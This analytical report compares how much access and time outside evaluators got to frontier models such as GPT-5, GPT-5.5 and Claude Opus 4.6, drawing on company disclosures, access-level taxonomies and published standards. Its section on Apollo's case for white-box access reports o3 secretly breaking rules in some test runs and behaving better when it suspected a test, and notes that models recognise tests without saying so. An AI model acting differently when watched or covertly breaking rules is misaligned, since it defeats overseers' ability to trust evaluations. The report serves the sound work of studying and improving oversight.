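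The critics are right about access. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Employees, unlike these evaluators, are rarely restricted to speaking with approved colleagues about agreed questions. The evaluators' lack of access to Slack matters because messages record what people thought before they knew the outcome. An evaluator who sees only the final safety documents may never learn that two engineers had argued against them.

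OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved, and have a process for getting its statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

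Ahmad's claim is fair for the technical material. Few outsiders have ever seen a frontier developer's training records, and most OpenAI employees probably can't open all of them either. The argument about standards is weaker, because Altman's promise was clear enough without a standard, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month before OpenAI's announcement, under the same lack of rules. Needing time is a better excuse, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI gave a date by which assessors will have the access Altman described.

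On publishing results, OpenAI has come closer to its promise. Apollo and Transluce both control their own conclusions and can explain how redactions affected them. The attestation rule and the ban on publishing results about internal models are large exceptions, but they are at least public.

thezvi also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is largely correct for this first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. But they haven't finalised the details.

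Nathan Calvin, who called METR's scope extremely narrow, still thinks the four collaborations are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Transluce may provide an early sign of whether OpenAI does. Its pilot should end around mid-January, and it has promised to report what additional access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

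## How the disclosures compare with published standards

Evaluators and developers still disagree about how much access is enough. The EU Code gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, but offers little guidance on which depth of access suits which test. Two later documents are more specific.

### What counts as enough access

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets out the evaluators' own minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency. It asks for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Under this rule, the access an evaluator needs depends on what is being evaluated. METR didn't need access to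 o3's reasoning to measure how long a task the model could finish, but did need it to check properly for sandbagging.

The forum also recommends that evaluators receive the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and any known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), evaluators should be able to as well. The forum's view of how much time evaluators need is close to the Code's. miclchen quotes the forum as saying that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

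Charnock and colleagues separate three things often grouped together as "access": what an evaluator can do with the model, what it knows about the model, and how much time it has for the evaluation. More of one doesn't necessarily make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can only send messages to a model will probably miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even with a complete copy of the training data.

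They then define three access levels, each of which includes the one below.

At AL1, an evaluator can question the model before release, compare several checkpoints, use a helpful-only version, read the chain of thought and switch the safety filters on and off. The developer describes its safeguards in some detail but gives only brief assurances about its own test results.

At AL2, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, control how it selects words, and see the probability it assigned to each word and the filters' result for each message. The developer explains how it ran its own tests. At AL3, evaluators can see and alter the model's internals, and they receive the developer's full test reports and transcripts.

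Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. Their scale is stricter than the rough three-way division many people use, because they count reading the chain of thought as black-box access.

The paper is inconsistent about how much time evaluators get. Its tables give them at least 20 business days even at AL1, but its text describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to rerun tests or design their own. The tables are the better guide because they give a number. The paper also treats the Code's 20 days as a requirement, although the Code only calls that period appropriate.

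### The disclosed windows in business days

The table below converts the windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed into business days, counting Monday to Friday and ignoring public holidays. The conversions are the author's own. In the GPT-5 row, for example, METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August. That is 17 business days, with two in the first week and five in each of the next three. If METR kept its access until the day before the release on 7 August, it had 20. METR said the evaluation itself took three weeks, or 15 business days.

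| Model | Evaluator | Access window | Time spent testing | Longest figure as a share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 5 | Not given | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 5 | Not given | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Not given | About 5 | 25% |
| o3 | METR | Not given | 15, or 10 to 11 if OpenAI meant calendar days | 50% to 75% |
| GPT-5 | METR | 17 to 20 | 15 | 85% to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 5 | Fewer than 5 | 25% |
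| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | At least 9 | 9 or 10 | 45% to 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Not given | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 5 | At least 2 to 3 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Not given | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 5 | Not given | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | At most 8 | Not given | At most 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Not given | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | 3 | Not given | 15% |

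GPT-5 is the only model whose outside evaluators might have had 20 days of access, and they probably didn't. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside evaluator of GPT-5 had more than three weeks of continuous access. Either METR's access ended at about the time it shared its preliminary results, or OpenAI was counting the time METR spent testing.

The Code's 20 days also cover design and analysis, so an evaluation listed at 6 days was not necessarily 14 days short. The first four models in the table were also released before the Code. Still, except for o3 and GPT-5, no evaluator in the table appears to have had more than ten days of access, and it seems unlikely that they all did half their work outside that period.

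The dates for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled, so they are worth checking against METR's reports before relying on them. The list appears to contain at least one error. It credits Stein and colleagues with the statement that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that statement is in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues. The footnote is their reading of Anthropic's system card, not separate evidence from the evaluators.

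Undisclosed access periods may differ considerably from the disclosed ones. In a survey included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's written answers are about GPT-5.5, although the survey form listed GPT-5 as the company's model. If the figure is also for GPT-5.5, an evaluator whose identity isn't public had about twice as long as SecureBio. The table omits two longer periods because the developers named no evaluator: more than five weeks for Grok 4, and more than a month of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards.

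Anthropic published an unflattering access window of three working days, so the windows developers left out were not necessarily worse than the ones they published. It is therefore unclear which way the omissions distort the picture.

### What nine companies disclosed in 2026

The institute gathered its evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the index covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not the models released later that summer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the index began. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

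Disclosure of testers' names improved. Google, which hadn't named its testers in the previous edition, named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta, which had published nothing about outside tests of Llama 4, listed eight organisations for Muse Spark, though some seem to have helped Meta design and interpret tests as well as run them. Z.ai had reported working with a Chinese state research academy on an earlier model, but now said it had commissioned no outside tests of the dangers it prioritises. The institute found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral.

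Google named more external evaluators for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none had more than three weeks of access. At least one evaluator had three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and Meta did not give a figure for how long their evaluators had access.

The institute added a question about each evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and "material commercial dependency". OpenAI answered that CAISI, UK AISI and METR had none of the three. It said that Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio had no governance ties, but it left them off both its list of evaluators with no financial ties and its list of those with no commercial dependency.

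OpenAI didn't say what those ties were, and they may only be fees for the tests. But the EU Code requires external evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer, so OpenAI should explain why it couldn't put three of its regular evaluators on that list. OpenAI also said it gives all its evaluators API credits as needed and that neither side regards them as a financial incentive.

Google said it checks its evaluators' independence beforehand and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. For Anthropic, the institute recorded no information about financial or commercial ties.

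The companies also differ on publication. Anthropic's evaluators can publish after the company has reviewed their work and perhaps redacted it. Google selected only one option on the form, under which it provides its own summary of the findings, and added that it has the final say over what goes in. OpenAI selected five, including one under which findings stay internal. It explained that some evaluators prefer this, for example for some of the tests by CAISI and UK AISI. A system card may therefore omit a government tester's findings because the tester preferred to keep them internal.

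OpenAI also explained in its answers why METR was missing from the GPT-5.5 card. METR had early access to the model but chose not to evaluate it because METR was short of capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

The index has a separate entry for independent review, in which outside experts check the developer's own tests and its interpretation of the results. The institute found no mention of such a review for any of the nine flagship models. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but these are separate from the system cards. Independent review could be more useful than another week of outside testing, because developers run most of the tests themselves and have unlimited time with every model version.

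### Grading the releases by access level

These survey answers make it possible to grade two releases by the levels in the taxonomy.

Based on Google's answers, no outside evaluator of Gemini 3.1 Pro had the access that AL1 calls for. Google said that the deepest access any evaluator had was to the model with its safety filters off, but AL1 also calls for a helpful-only version. It said the longest access window was at most 15 business days, and AL1 calls for 20.

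GPT-5.5 does better on model access. Some evaluators had a helpful-only or base model, OpenAI shared the chain of thought with those who needed it, and UK AISI saw unpublished details of the safeguards. This access covers most of AL1 and a little beyond it, but GPT-5.5 falls short of AL1 on time for the same reason as Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can tell from a maximum that every evaluator fell short of a level, but not that any one of them reached it, because the evaluator with the deepest access may not have had the longest window.

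OpenAI has not published enough to grade the access that external evaluators had to GPT-5.6 Sol. It showed UK AISI how its filters labelled each attempt to get past them, which is a feature of AL2, but it gave no dates for UK AISI's or METR's work. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro discloses even less, giving neither the dates nor the depth of access.

### The STREAM comparison

STREAM is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology, mainly the developer's own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper left out red teaming and trials with human participants, and so excluded much of what outside evaluators do, but one of its examples shows what an outside test can add.

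OpenAI ran o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better than o1. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier test had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring it, but someone who read only that report would have missed the improvement.

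Reed and colleagues also accepted a third party's assurance that a detail was in order if the developer had withheld it because it was sensitive. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing who the third party is.

Under STREAM, developers should state how long they had to interpret the results before release. Adding a line on how long outside evaluators had would take them almost no extra work.

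### Apollo's case for white-box access

More time might not have let Apollo Research assess Claude Opus 4.6, because the model could recognize that it was being tested. In May 2026, Apollo argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with the auditing institute AVERI, that outside evaluators need deeper access to deal with this problem. The paper draws on an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3.

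When the researchers removed the passages of o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, the share of runs in which it secretly broke the rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So suspecting a test made o3 behave better. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment because it can at most read the reasoning, not change it.

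Reading a model's reasoning also misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Anthropic found signs of this unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity 6.5% of the time, while the model voiced its suspicions only 0.8% of the time. Using a newer technique that turns internal activity into text, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time when the model had said nothing.

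Apollo wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations. It also wants them to be able to use any method the developer has found for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own tests relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

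The last proposal is the easiest to defend because it relies on what the developer has already shown it thinks a proper test requires, rather than on an abstract standard of adequate access. If Anthropic needed to suppress Opus 4.6's suspicions to trust its own results, Apollo needed to do the same to trust its results.

Apollo slightly overstates its case when it says evaluators must assume that awareness of testing always affects black-box results. A black-box test that catches a model cheating customers is still informative. Apollo also has a commercial interest, since it does paid work and specialises in the tests that would use this access. Its argument is mainly about deception. SecureBio's biology tests would gain much less from access to activations than from a version of the model that doesn't refuse, unless the model was hiding its capabilities.

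Most of the evidence comes from developers, working alone or with Apollo, so it shows what white-box methods can do with the developer's help. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model. Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI may change that.

### A sprint before release

METR objects to the timing because a few weeks of intense testing before launch does little about earlier dangers. Thieves can steal a model's parameters once training begins, and a model can cause harm while only the company is using it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

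OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use within the company. Giving METR 40 business days would not have reduced the risk from that internal use. A longer window could even add to the danger, because someone might steal the finished model from the company's servers during the extra weeks before anyone outside knew it existed. Companies can instead finish outside tests before broad internal use, as xAI says it did for Grok 4.

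The pre-release sprint is still useful for risks that begin at release. Customers can't misuse a model until they have it, and the developer can still fix a jailbreak that UK AISI finds a week before launch. Longer and deeper testing before release is worthwhile for these risks. But for theft and internal misbehaviour, evaluators need to start much earlier and come back regularly, as METR did in its four-company pilot.

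### Security, staff and launch dates

Developers tend to treat outside testing as an optional supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims about safety, make the methods more independent and add expertise. The case against going further rests on three drawbacks, which Charnock and colleagues describe and try to address.

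Security is the most serious concern about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who learns how to get past a safety filter could leak the method. One who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out the model's size and design. An evaluator who tests for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do a lot through an API, without the parameters leaving the developer's servers. For more sensitive work, evaluators can work at the developer's offices, using temporary accounts that give access only to the files they need and log their activity. Banks, drug makers and other businesses already give inspectors access on similar terms. Sealed computing environments, like the one Google and MLCommons used to test a small model, could protect both sides, though they are still awkward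 to run for large models.

The reply works well for AL2, where the risks are modest and the safeguards familiar. It is less convincing for AL3, because nobody had tried white-box access on these terms. Caution about AL3 is a reason to start with two or three well-vetted evaluators rather than refuse everyone.

External evaluations also take up the developer's staff time. Somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and the people who know how are usually busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to liaise with evaluators, and adopting a standard such as AEF-1 so that the two sides needn't negotiate every evaluation from scratch. For companies of this size, that should be enough. Staff shortages at the evaluators are harder to fix. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 partly because it had too few people, and a liaison at OpenAI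 wouldn't have changed that.

The last objection is that 20 business days could delay a release. If the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the evaluators' results may also apply to a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues answer that deeper access can partly make up for a short window. With word probabilities, for instance, an evaluator can get a precise result from fewer runs. But they say evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access, so this helps only with methods the evaluator has already mastered.

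It would be better for evaluators to spend most of the 20 days on an early checkpoint, then repeat a few of the most important tests on the final one. UK AISI did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. The developer would lose a few days at the end instead of a month, if it invited the evaluators in early enough.
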